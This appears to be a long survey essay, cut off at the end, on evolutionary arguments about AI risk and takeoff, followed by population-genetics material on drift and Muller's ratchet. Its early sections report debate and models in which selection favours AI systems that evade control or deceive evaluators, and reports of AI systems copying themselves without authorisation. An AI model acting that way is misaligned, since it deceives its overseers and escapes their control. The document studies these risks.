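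His reply works as long as each selector can see the trait and wants it. If a filter blocks harmful models and people keep copying whichever ones get through, evasion will spread whether or not anyone wants it.

### Breeding for intelligence

The sharpest disagreement is over the comparison with domestication. Breeders selected cattle for milk and crops for yield, which did not help the cattle or crops escape human control. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and Müller and colleagues argue that this closes the gap in ability that makes control possible. Boudry points to chess programs, which have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program's ability is useful only for chess, while an agent that can write code and persuade people could also use those abilities to avoid control.

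We can state the disagreement more exactly with Price's equation. Let y be a system's cognitive ability and z its controllability. Suppose copying is accurate and relative fitness rises by b₁ for each unit of ability and by b₂ for each unit of controllability. Selection then changes average controllability by

Δz̄ = b₁Cov(y, z) + b₂Var(z).

If ability and controllability are unrelated, the first term is zero, as with cattle and milk. If more able systems are harder to control, the first term is negative, and control declines unless selection for controllability outweighs that effect. Boudry expects the second term to outweigh the first because AI companies retrain models that deceive people. Müller and colleagues expect a negative first term and doubt that selectors can reliably tell which systems are safe.

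*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) showed how strong such a side effect can be. The researchers gave 20 AI agents arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on the same language model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers were free, but every token of output (a word or part of a word) cost 1. When an agent went bankrupt, a language model created a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the rules or their results.

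When errors cost money, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When tokens cost money, the average agent initially used 309 tokens and so lost 209 units a round, enough to bankrupt it in the fifth round. Token use fell to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although the rules did not penalise accuracy. Agents that used fewer tokens tended to make more mistakes, with a correlation of 0.82 between token use and accuracy across all agents.

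Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though over ten runs that change could be due to chance. If anything, the rewriting itself tended to improve accuracy, and selection in the token market overcame that tendency.

This is a clear case of a market ruining a trait without anyone choosing to, but it isn't evidence of a drive for power. The customers were also unusually passive and kept paying for wrong answers, whereas real customers would leave if they noticed. The result is therefore most relevant to qualities that buyers can't easily check, and controllability may well be one of them.

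### The replies of July 2026

In their reply to Boudry's letter, Müller and colleagues argue that breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by their behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare disasters. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing the problem. They also cite reports that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation. They regard this copying as a possible route to the ecosystem scenario, not as a result of evolution. Because the worst outcome is the collapse of society, they want regulation before the evidence is complete.

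In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged by behaviour for thousands of years, without knowing genetics. This shows that people can domesticate something they don't understand. It is a weaker answer to the worry about rare failures, because one bad dog can do only limited harm. He also objects that precaution can do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power prolonged the burning of fossil fuels.

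Boudry argues that a language model has no stake in deceiving people, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. He contrasts it with a moth that has deceptive wing markings. The moth doesn't intend anything either, but moths with better markings leave more offspring. Whether deception helps a system spread is the right test, but his answer may not hold for every AI system. If users keep a model because it wrongly convinces them that it did good work, its spread depends partly on fooling them.

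Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating agents. Boudry thinks some will probably get loose eventually, but he expects a lasting arms race, as with computer viruses, rather than a final defeat for humanity. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely wipe out their prey, though he mentions that humans hunted several large animals to extinction. That exception is awkward for his argument because humans are much more intelligent than the animals they hunted. He answers that feral AI systems would face domesticated ones as well as people.

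A third contribution asks how regulators would know that a system had become able to evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for five properties:

- The system can create new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- It has ways to vary, such as rewriting or merging.
- Something selects among the variants, such as a benchmark, user engagement or survival.
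- It has access to an outside environment, such as web browsers or cloud computers.

They would also require developers of powerful agents to record the agents' ancestry, and would forbid agents from deploying themselves without supervision. The list is useful because systems can have some of the properties without the others. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, has inheritance, variation and selection, but it runs in a closed environment with tests that people chose. But the proposal is less measurable than its title suggests, because its thresholds are mostly prohibitions and it doesn't specify how much variation or persistence would be too much.

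### Putting human choices into a model

Soon after Hendrycks's paper appeared, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that it contained only verbal arguments. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he asked for a formal model. It would assume that people will copy the AI systems that please them, at least at first, and that they can make an AI's rewards depend on its performance, as employers do with staff.

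The first assumption has a close counterpart in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, by the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris. AI programs design their successors, but people decide how many computing resources each program's successors get. If program m has fitness fₘ and proposes program n with probability Qₙₘ, the amount of n in the next generation is

yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t),

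where yₘ(t) is the current amount of m. People control f but not Q.

Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, because a program can design worse successors. A program's long-run success therefore depends on the fitness of all its descendants. For example, one program might have fitness 3 and successors that all have fitness 1, while another program and all its successors have fitness 2. The first has more descendants after one generation (3 to 2) but fewer after two (3 to 4). Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has some minimum chance of founding a line of unchanged copies.

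Selecting programs that please people is a weak safeguard. If fitness is the sum of real capability and success at deceiving evaluators, evolution increases both. A program with 6 points of capability and 3 of deception beats one with 8 points of capability and none of deception. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. That removes one opportunity for deception, but an objective test can still measure the wrong thing.

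*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) comes closer to Cowen's second assumption. In its model, people can restore AI instances, and behaviour that benefits humans survives only if it gives an AI lineage an advantage. A mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour can grow faster in the long run than either alone. This requires people to direct their help to the instances that behave well, and the AI lineages to keep needing that help. If people's accuracy in directing help falls below a certain threshold, selection favours no helpful behaviour, even if the AI systems can't restore themselves. The model supports Cowen's optimism only if people can tell which systems behave well.

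### Disagreements about facts and about "selection"

Whether a market of AI models undergoes "natural selection" depends largely on the definition. Such a market can meet Lewontin's minimal conditions, but it mostly doesn't meet a definition that requires blind selection. Boudry and Friederich call the question of whether breeding counts as natural selection "a merely verbal dispute". Whether sugar beet "manipulated" farmers by becoming sweeter, an example from Müller and colleagues, is also a verbal dispute, because everyone agrees about what happened.

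The word "competition" causes a similar confusion. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes competitive pressure from selection pressure, noting that competitive pressure can exist even where adaptation is impossible. Fierce competition between AI companies therefore doesn't show that any trait is spreading because it is heritable and successful.

The factual disagreements would remain even if everyone adopted the same definitions. One is whether more capable AI systems are harder to control, and by how much. Another is whether companies and regulators select for safety strongly enough to offset any added difficulty. A third is how soon AI systems might reproduce without permission, and whether defenders could contain them.

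The dispute over deception may be the easiest of these to test. Boudry says a Darwinian explanation would require deceptive systems to outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass the trait on. The ancestry records Rana and Singh propose would help researchers check this by comparing how many successors deceptive and honest models leave and how often those successors deceive.

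## Arguments from human evolution to rapid growth in AI capabilities

The origin of human intelligence could be a useful precedent for AI even if AI systems don't evolve. People draw three conclusions from it. The first is that engineers can build machines as intelligent as people. The second is that the computation evolution used is an upper limit on the computation needed to build them. The third and most disputed is that AI abilities may grow as abruptly as human abilities did. Each conclusion needs separate evidence, because such machines could be possible but require more computation than is available, and even with enough computation, their abilities might grow gradually.

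### Whether engineers can do what evolution did

In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before engineers managed it, and he thought intelligent animals showed that thinking machines were possible too. The philosopher David Chalmers later reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and if evolution can do that, people can probably do it too before long.

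A single example proves that something is physically possible, but not that it is easy to find. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, imagine that intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Anyone who asked how easily intelligence evolves would still live on a planet where it had evolved. We therefore cannot infer from our own existence whether the evolution of intelligence is common or extremely rare. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence can only come from places with observers.

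How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were chosen at random from everyone who exists. Everyone is in one of those ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more people. Tails creates 100 times as many people, which cancels the first effect and leaves the odds even.

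The self-indication assumption (SIA) saves the feasibility argument. If intelligence evolves easily, there are some 10^1000 times as many observers in our position, and no realistic amount of contrary evidence could outweigh that. This is suspicious, because it settles a question about biology using almost no biological evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), our existence alone favours neither view, so we have to look for evidence that could have turned out differently.

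Convergent evolution is evidence of this kind. The selection effect guarantees that each necessary step happened once among our ancestors, but not that it happened anywhere else. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system, at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories and the use of tools, and so, separately, did crows and elephants. Getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal was therefore probably not a freak accident. The evidence doesn't reach the origin of nervous systems, which Shulman and Bostrom take to have happened only once, or the final stretch from crow to human. (People may have prevented a second case of human-level intelligence by taking over the planet first.)

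Timing gives another clue. Call a step hard if it would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps in a row within a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce people and may have 1.1 billion habitable years left, so among planets that succeed at all, the share that succeed as early as Earth did is about

(4.5/5.6)ⁿ.

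This probability is about 21% with seven hard steps and about 1% with twenty, so the record is consistent with a few hard steps but not with hundreds. The same model makes it unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. However, the model limits only the number of hard steps, not how improbable each one was. A step with odds of one in 10^1000 would leave the same timing as a merely difficult one, because we would only see the cases where it happened in time.

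Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the feasibility argument still holds, with strong support under SIA and perhaps moderate support under SSA. Direct evidence has since made much of this argument unnecessary. AI agents can solve a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in under four days, so evidence from octopuses is no longer needed to show that engineers can build machines capable of advanced mathematics. The argument from evolution now matters mainly for abilities that no machine has yet shown.

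Gradient descent on large networks found workable algorithms for intelligence within a few decades, which is also some evidence that such algorithms are not extremely rare. But those networks learned mostly from human writing, so their success is weaker evidence about how hard it is to produce intelligence where none already exists.

### What evolution's computation implies about cost

With enough computing power, an engineer could in principle repeat evolution in a simulation, without needing a theory of intelligence. The computation done by animals' nervous systems during evolution might then serve as a rough upper limit on the computation needed to create human-level AI.

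Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to replay the evolution of nervous systems. They assigned each of 10^19 insects 100,000 neurons, about as many as a fruit fly has, and multiplied by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. Replaying a billion years in one year means simulating those neurons a billion times faster than real time. With a very simple model that uses 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, this takes 10^37 operations per second. Their estimates range from 10^31 with coarser models to 10^44 with more detailed ones. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16 operations per second, and they thought that even another century of Moore's law would not close the gap.

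Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate in 2020. It was part of a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, explains her method in a 2022 guide. Cotra asked how much computation it took to "train" the human brain, and gave several answers, which she called biological anchors. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the average ancestor did as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time. With 10^4 operations per second for each worm and 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, the total is

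10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 operations.

(A billion years is closer to 3 × 10^16 seconds, but a factor of three hardly matters here.)

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. The evolution anchor, 10^41 operations, is 200 trillion times that. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would take another 20 years to reach the anchor, and money and electricity would probably run out before then.

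Cotra gave this anchor only 10% of the weight in her forecast. Another of her anchors is based on the computation in one human brain from birth to age 32, which comes to about 10^28 operations after some adjustments, just 20 times the figure for Grok 4. Both are reasonable ways to count the computation it took to train a human brain, but they differ by a factor of ten trillion.

The 10^41 estimate could also be far too high or far too low, so it isn't really an upper bound. Much of natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence, such as contests between immune systems and parasites, or weeding out the same lethal mutations over and over. An engineer could avoid such waste, but Shulman and Bostrom found no basis for saying whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that Cotra's upper bound may instead be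 vastly understated. One reason it might be is that a simulation has to compute animals' bodies and surroundings, which evolution didn't have to do. And if evolution needed so much luck that it would succeed on only one of many planets, a reliable replay would need to simulate many planets too.

Developers train one network at a time by gradient descent, largely on text that people wrote, so a model gets many of the products of evolution and culture without repeating the computation behind them. The evolution anchor estimates the computation needed to replay evolution, a method that AI companies don't use.

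Cotra's overall forecast, with a median around 2050, now looks about twenty years too late according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). The evolution anchor was not the culprit, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out. The main error was in algorithmic progress. Effective compute, which is the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it, grew about 10.7-fold a year, where the forecast had assumed 3.6-fold. Over five years that is the difference between a factor of 600 and a factor of 140,000. (The article gives the evolution anchor as 10^45, but the figure in Cotra's report is 10^41.)

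### A small change in brains and a large change in abilities

A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The two lineages separated about six million years ago, less than 1% of the time since the first nervous systems evolved. Chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites, while humans have walked on the Moon. If such a small change in brains made such a large difference in capabilities, a modest improvement to an AI system might also greatly increase its capabilities.

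Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave this argument an economic form in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked what return a mind gets on cognitive investment, such as extra brain tissue, more computing power or better algorithms. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so selection enlarges a brain only while the added ability increases reproduction by more than the extra energy use reduces it. Our ancestors' brains kept growing for a long time, which suggests that the returns were not falling off steeply. Humans also achieve vastly more than chimpanzees without having brains a thousand times larger.

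Yudkowsky expected AI to have a further advantage, because people could not use their new abilities to redesign their own brains, while an AI system could work on its own design. If each unit of improvement lets the system find k more units, one unit eventually grows to a total of 2 when k is 0.5, and to 10 when k is 0.9. When k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit unless k later falls below 1.

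Evidence from human evolution can't determine k. The fossil record is evidence about how many more offspring hominids had because of additional brain tissue, whereas k depends on how much more AI research an AI system can do after each improvement. Large reproductive gains from additional brain tissue are at best weak evidence that improving an AI system would greatly increase the research it can do.

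Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that human evolution is a poor precedent for a sudden jump in AI capabilities. In his view, evolution had hardly selected the ancestors of chimpanzees for skill at technology or science. When an ability has not been selected for, easy improvements to it go unused, and a small change can produce a huge jump. Humans are also better than chimpanzees at the problems chimpanzees actually face, but by much less. AI developers are always trying to make their systems more useful, so they tend to find the easy improvements early. Christiano therefore expected growth to be fast but continuous. As a test of this view, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

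His argument is strongest for abilities that developers have worked on for years, but developers sometimes overlook things. Before 2024 they put comparatively little effort into training language models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released the first such models in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best score on an index that combines results from many benchmarks has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. In another analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 and found that the best score rose almost twice as fast over roughly the next two years as it had over the previous two.

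The speed-up in progress fits Christiano's account of the chimpanzees quite well, since it came when developers began to train for something they had neglected. It was also much smaller than the gap between chimpanzees' termite sticks and humans' Moon rockets. However, an index has no natural unit, so a steady 14 points a year could hide a sudden change in what people can do with the models.

Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named the more dramatic possibility a "sharp left turn" in 2022. He expected that at some point an AI system would begin to generalise far beyond its training and master fields such as physics and bioengineering in quick succession, without needing training in each. Similarly, natural selection never favoured humans for their skill at rocket engineering, yet they reached the Moon. Most of Soares's essay concerns whether an AI system's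 goals would survive such a jump, which is a separate question from whether the jump will happen.

### Cultural transmission as the cause of the human jump

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) argues for an alternative explanation, that people's ability to pass on what they learned changed abruptly. Nearly all of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. It passes on mainly its genes, which change very slowly. Once people could teach each other, each generation started with part of what the last one knew.

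Pope illustrates the difference with a rough calculation. If a brain makes two learning updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while the genome gets one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning reaches the next generation, culture changes about 100,000 times as fast as the genome. The figure shouldn't be taken literally, because nobody knows how to compare one update in a brain with one generation of selection. But the gap is so wide that even large errors wouldn't change the conclusion.

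The archaeological record supports Pope's account. People have had brains about as large as ours for perhaps 300,000 years, yet farming is only about 12,000 years old and writing about 5,000, so larger brains alone evidently weren't enough to produce them. Larger brains may still have been necessary, since chimpanzees also learn from each other but their culture accumulates very little. The most likely explanation combines the two accounts: a fairly small change in brains made culture cumulative, and culture then produced the rest of the growth in human capabilities.

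Pope's next step is to argue that AI has no such reserve of wasted learning waiting for release. In evolution, the slow outer process of selection shaped a fast inner process of learning and then threw away its results every generation. AI developers put most of their computation into the learning itself and keep the product. They do train many new models from scratch, but recovering the computation spent on earlier ones would gain little. If each model uses five times as much computation as the one before, all its predecessors together used

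1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + … = 1/4

as much as the newest. Inheriting all of it perfectly would be worth an extra 25%. For a thousand equal generations of animals, the corresponding gain is a thousandfold.

This covers what models learn in training, but models also learn while being used. An agent may spend hours discovering how a company's software behaves, and if nobody saves its notes, the next agent has to start from nothing, rather like animals before culture. Developers have begun to fix this with stored memories and with agents that share their findings, as the 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes did. It is unclear how much this could increase what models can do, and Pope's sum doesn't measure it.

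Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, answered Pope in a 2025 review of the sharp-left-turn debate. He agrees that evolution is a poor model of how people train AI. But he thinks Pope overlooks that human culture was so powerful because people also produced the knowledge they passed on. They came up with ideas, threw out the ones that didn't make sense and built on the rest, with no teacher who already knew the answers. Byrnes calls this autonomous learning. A language model trained on human text receives what others learned this way, but that doesn't show that it can continue the process by itself. On this view, AI has not yet made the whole jump in capabilities that humans made.

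Byrnes also expects the most powerful AI to learn more like brains do, continuously, while it works. If he is right, the fairly smooth progress of language models is a poor guide to what would follow.

Pope's reply answers the simplest version of the argument, in which human history shows that intelligence in general takes off suddenly, but not Byrnes's version. Byrnes's version depends on whether AI systems can accumulate new knowledge by themselves, which has to be answered with evidence about AI systems. Mathematical work from 2026 suggests that they can, at least where a program such as Lean can check every step. Most research has no such checker, and the best evidence about AI systems' abilities in that research comes from AI companies' own laboratories.

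### AI systems that do AI research

Pope allowed that a fast takeoff could occur if AI systems did AI research or sought out training data that gave them new abilities. He expected both routes to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, with a sharp upward bend around the time AI systems contribute more to AI research than people do.

OpenAI has published measurements of how near that point is. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model.

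Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported in September that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' work. People still seem to contribute most by deciding which ideas deserve more effort, which is close to what Byrnes means by autonomous learning.

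Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same kind of company data to argue that popular forecasts far exceed what AI systems achieve in real work. The evaluator METR rates AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete take a person. At a success rate of 80%, task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times what Naam found for real work at OpenAI and 41 times what he found at Google. For *AI 2027*, an influential 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly automates AI research, the ratios were 111 and 114. He also found that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied.

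Benchmark tasks are tidy and clearly scored, so part of the gap probably reflects messy instructions and unfamiliar code, not a lack of raw ability. But the speed of AI research depends on how well AI systems handle messy work. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, likewise accepts that AI systems are making AI research much easier but doubts that this leads to a fast takeoff. In the earlier sum, this means he expects something to keep k down.

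The success rates can be turned into a rough speed. Suppose research consisted entirely of equal tasks, agents finished their share instantly, and people did the rest at the old pace and lost no time checking. If agents complete a fraction a of the tasks, research then goes

1/(1 − a)

times as fast. That is 1.3 times for March's 23% and 1.9 times for October's 46%. The true gain may well be smaller, since checking takes time and some tasks are much longer than others, although agents can also run experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered with.

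The same formula gives a tenfold speed-up at 90% and a hundredfold one at 99%. Steady growth in what agents can do could therefore suddenly speed up research, but only near the end, when the remaining tasks are the ones agents find hardest. The chimpanzee comparison can't help predict how quickly agents will master those tasks.

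## How random drift erodes useful traits in small populations

Genetic drift matters most in small populations. Lightning may kill a fast gazelle, and a slow one may happen to raise several calves. In a large population, such accidents mostly cancel out, but in a small one they can eliminate a useful trait even while selection favours it.

### Drift without selection

The simplest model of drift, named after Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher, leaves out all differences in fitness. It starts with N haploid individuals, each of type A or type B, and repeats two steps:

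1. Create N new individuals. For each one, choose a parent at random from the old generation and copy its type. Some parents will have several offspring and others none.
2. Remove the old generation.

If there are ten individuals, five of them type A, the number of type A individuals in the next generation is like the number of heads in ten coin tosses. It is exactly five only about a quarter of the time. If it is seven, the next set of parents is 70% type A, and nothing pushes the number back towards five. Sooner or later it reaches zero or ten, and without new mutations it stays there.

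On average, diversity declines at a steady rate. Let H be the chance that two individuals in the population are of different types. Two members of the next generation have the same parent with probability 1/N, in which case they are identical. Otherwise they have different parents, whose types differ with probability H. Each generation therefore multiplies H by 1 − 1/N, and after t generations

Hₜ = H₀(1 − 1/N)ᵗ.

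In organisms with one copy of each gene, a population of 100 loses half its genetic diversity to drift in about 69 generations, and a population of 10,000 in about 6,900. The approximation in *Allele Frequency Spectra as a General Tool for Modeling Genetic Diversity* implies that organisms with two copies lose diversity more slowly, at about 1/(2N) per generation, where N is the population size. Nothing in this model of drift is specific to genes, and model collapse in AI also involves repeated sampling.

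### When chance outweighs selection

Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, calculated how often a variant takes over when selection and drift both act on it. In the haploid case, selection changes a variant's frequency x by sx(1 − x) per generation on average, and drift adds a random change with variance x(1 − x)/N. Let u(x) be the chance that a variant at frequency x eventually reaches fixation. This chance already takes account of everything that could happen later, so its average cannot change from one generation to the next. That requires

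sx(1 − x)u′ + [x(1 − x)/(2N)]u″ = 0.

The x(1 − x) terms cancel, which leaves u″ = −2Nsu′. Since u must be 0 when the variant is absent and 1 when everyone has it, a variant that starts at frequency p has a fixation probability of

u(p) = (1 − e^(−2Nsp))/(1 − e^(−2Ns)).

*Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* uses this haploid form. Kimura wrote the formula for organisms with two copies of each gene, so his version has 4N in place of 2N.

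As s approaches zero, the formula reduces to u = p, so a neutral variant's chance of taking over equals its current share of the population. For a new mutation, that share is 1/N. The table compares mutations that change fitness by 0.1% with a neutral one.

| Population size | Fixation of a harmful mutation (s = −0.001), relative to a neutral one | Fixation of a useful mutation (s = +0.001), relative to a neutral one |
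|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.00000004 | 20 |

The harmful mutation takes over about 90% as often as a neutral one in a population of 100, but practically never does in a population of 10,000.

Drift has no inherent direction. On average, it neither raises nor lowers the frequency of a neutral variant, and it can carry a useful mutation to fixation as well as a harmful one. Small populations decline because most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and selection in a small population is too weak to remove them.

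If 100 harmful mutations of the kind in the table arise for each useful one, harmful mutations reach fixation about 82 times as often as useful ones in a population of 100. With the same mix of new mutations in a population of 10,000, useful mutations reach fixation nearly five million times as often as harmful ones.

### Nearly neutral mutations and effective population size

Tomoko Ohta built her nearly neutral theory on this dependence on population size. She argued in the 1970s that many mutations are slightly harmful, with selection coefficients whose size, s, is close to 1/Nₑ, where Nₑ is the effective population size. According to *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts*, selection decides a mutation's fate when Nₑ times s is far above 10, and the mutation behaves as if neutral when the product is far below 1. In between, both selection and drift matter. Selection can therefore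 act against a mutation in a large population of fruit flies, even though the same mutation would be almost neutral in a small population of rhinoceroses.

Effective population size (Nₑ) is the size of an idealised population that would drift as fast as the real one. It is usually smaller than the number of individuals, for instance because a few parents produce most of the offspring. When population size varies over time, 1/Nₑ is roughly the average of 1/N across generations, so the smallest generations affect it most. A population that spends nine generations at 10,000 and one at 100 has an effective size of about 917, even though its average size is about 9,000.

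Harmful mutations elsewhere in the genome also speed up drift. An individual with many of them tends to leave few descendants, even if its other genes are useful, so chance plays a larger part in which other variants survive. Mawass, Matheson and colleagues (2026), in *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations*, simulated this effect and found that a population of 4,613 drifted as fast as an ideal population of 3,666.

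Chance can stop a useful variant from spreading even in a large population, because conditions change too. Kimura also considered a variant whose advantage varies at random from generation to generation. If its average advantage is a tenth of the variance and it starts at a frequency of 1%, it has only about a 3% chance of taking over in a very large population.

### Crossing a fitness valley

Drift can help a population improve. In the earlier landscape, the original type has a fitness of 1.00, mutation A alone gives 0.98, and A and B together give 1.05. By Kimura's formula, A has practically no chance of becoming fixed by itself in a population of 10,000. Each time A appears, the chance is about one in 1,300 in a population of 100 and about one in 160 in a population of 50. Once A is fixed, B has an advantage of about 7% and a good chance of spreading.

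Very large populations can get across another way, by producing so many mutants that B occurs in one of the few carriers of A before that lineage dies out. Populations are most likely to get stuck when they are large enough for selection to remove A efficiently but too small to produce the double mutant often.

Mawass and colleagues cite an experiment in which dividing an asexual population into fragments improved its adaptation, apparently because the fitness landscape was rugged. Small groups can evolve along different routes, and migrants can later spread the best result. Without migration or competition between the groups, most would keep whatever traits drift had left them.

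### Muller's ratchet and mutational meltdown

Harmful mutations are especially hard to get rid of in organisms that reproduce without recombination. A child inherits all its parent's mutations and may add its own, so it can't have fewer harmful mutations than its parent unless a new mutation reverses an earlier one. Hermann Muller pointed out in 1964 that if the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations all die childless by chance, their class is permanently lost. The next-best class is then the best, and eventually chance eliminates that one too. Biologists call this process Muller's ratchet.

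The best class can be surprisingly small. Gabriel, Lynch and Bürger (1993), in *Muller's Ratchet and Mutational Meltdowns*, give its approximate share in a large population as

e^(−U(1 − s)/s),

where U is the average number of new harmful mutations per birth and s is here the fraction by which each one reduces survival. If U is 0.5 and s is 0.1, the share is about 1.1%, or roughly six individuals in a population of 512. If s is only 0.01, the share is so tiny that no realistic population would contain even one such individual. The ratchet therefore turns faster when mutations are milder, but each click does less damage.

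At first the population may stay the same size, because most organisms produce more offspring than they need to replace themselves. *Quantifying the threat of extinction from Muller's ratchet*, which concerns the Amazon molly, an asexual fish, calculates how many clicks this surplus can absorb. If parents can leave at most R offspring each, the population starts to shrink after

ln(1/R)/ln(1 − s)

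clicks. With R = 10 and s = 0.01, that is about 229. The smaller population then drifts more, fixes harmful mutations more easily and shrinks further. This spiral is mutational meltdown, one form of what conservation biologists call an extinction vortex.

Gabriel and colleagues simulated this process with asexual populations that began without harmful mutations. Each generation started with a fixed number of young, and any survivors had enough offspring to restore that number. A population died out when none of its young survived to reproduce. With an average of 0.5 new harmful mutations per birth, the average number of generations to extinction was as follows.

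| Young per generation | Each mutation cuts survival by 10% | By 1% | By 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 38 | 197 | 1,342 |
| 32 | 96 | 472 | 3,578 |
| 128 | 206 | 846 | 6,409 |
| 512 | 428 | 1,308 | 9,529 |

A 64-fold increase in size thus extended survival only about 7- to 11-fold.

Moderately harmful mutations are the most dangerous to a small population. In another set of simulations, with eight young per generation and one new mutation per 100 births, populations lasted 20,804 generations on average when each mutation cut survival by 46%. They lasted 1,295 generations when the cut was 10% and 5,609 when it was 1%. Selection removes the worst mutations before they can spread, while the mildest do little harm even in large numbers. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that a DNA repair system that turns lethal damage into mild damage can help an individual survive but make its asexual lineage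 die out sooner.

Meltdown could also have medical uses. In *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates*, Lansch‐Justen, Cusseddu and colleagues (2022) calculate how long drugs that raise a virus's mutation rate would take to wipe out a population of it.

### What can stop the decline

The simulations by Gabriel and colleagues contain no useful mutations, so their populations can only get worse. In reality, useful mutations can compensate for harmful ones, and one large improvement can offset many small losses. *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation* reports this effect in simulated populations of 20,000 sexually reproducing individuals, even with two new harmful mutations per birth and only one useful mutation per 1,000 births.

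Small populations have fewer births and therefore fewer useful mutations, a problem that Mawass and colleagues call "mutational drought". They assume two new harmful mutations per birth and 1,000 harmful mutations for each useful one. In their basic model, populations below a critical size of about 3,700 lose fitness faster than they gain it. If a population of that size shrinks slightly, its gains slow by 85% as much as its losses speed up. When the environment also worsens enough to cut fitness by 10% over about 6,000 generations, the critical size rises to about 4,700, and a slight drop in population then slows gains more than it speeds up losses. These thresholds depend on the assumed mutation rates, so they are not safe minimum sizes for any particular species.

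Recombination stops the ratchet by re-creating individuals with few mutations. Suppose two haploid parents each carry one harmful mutation, in different genes on different chromosomes. On average, a quarter of their offspring inherit neither. Another quarter inherit both, which makes it easier for selection to remove the two mutations together. (The same mixing brings useful mutations together, which is the Fisher–Muller effect.)

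Immigrants can bring back variants that the local population has lost entirely, which recombination alone can't do.

### Laboratory populations with tiny bottlenecks

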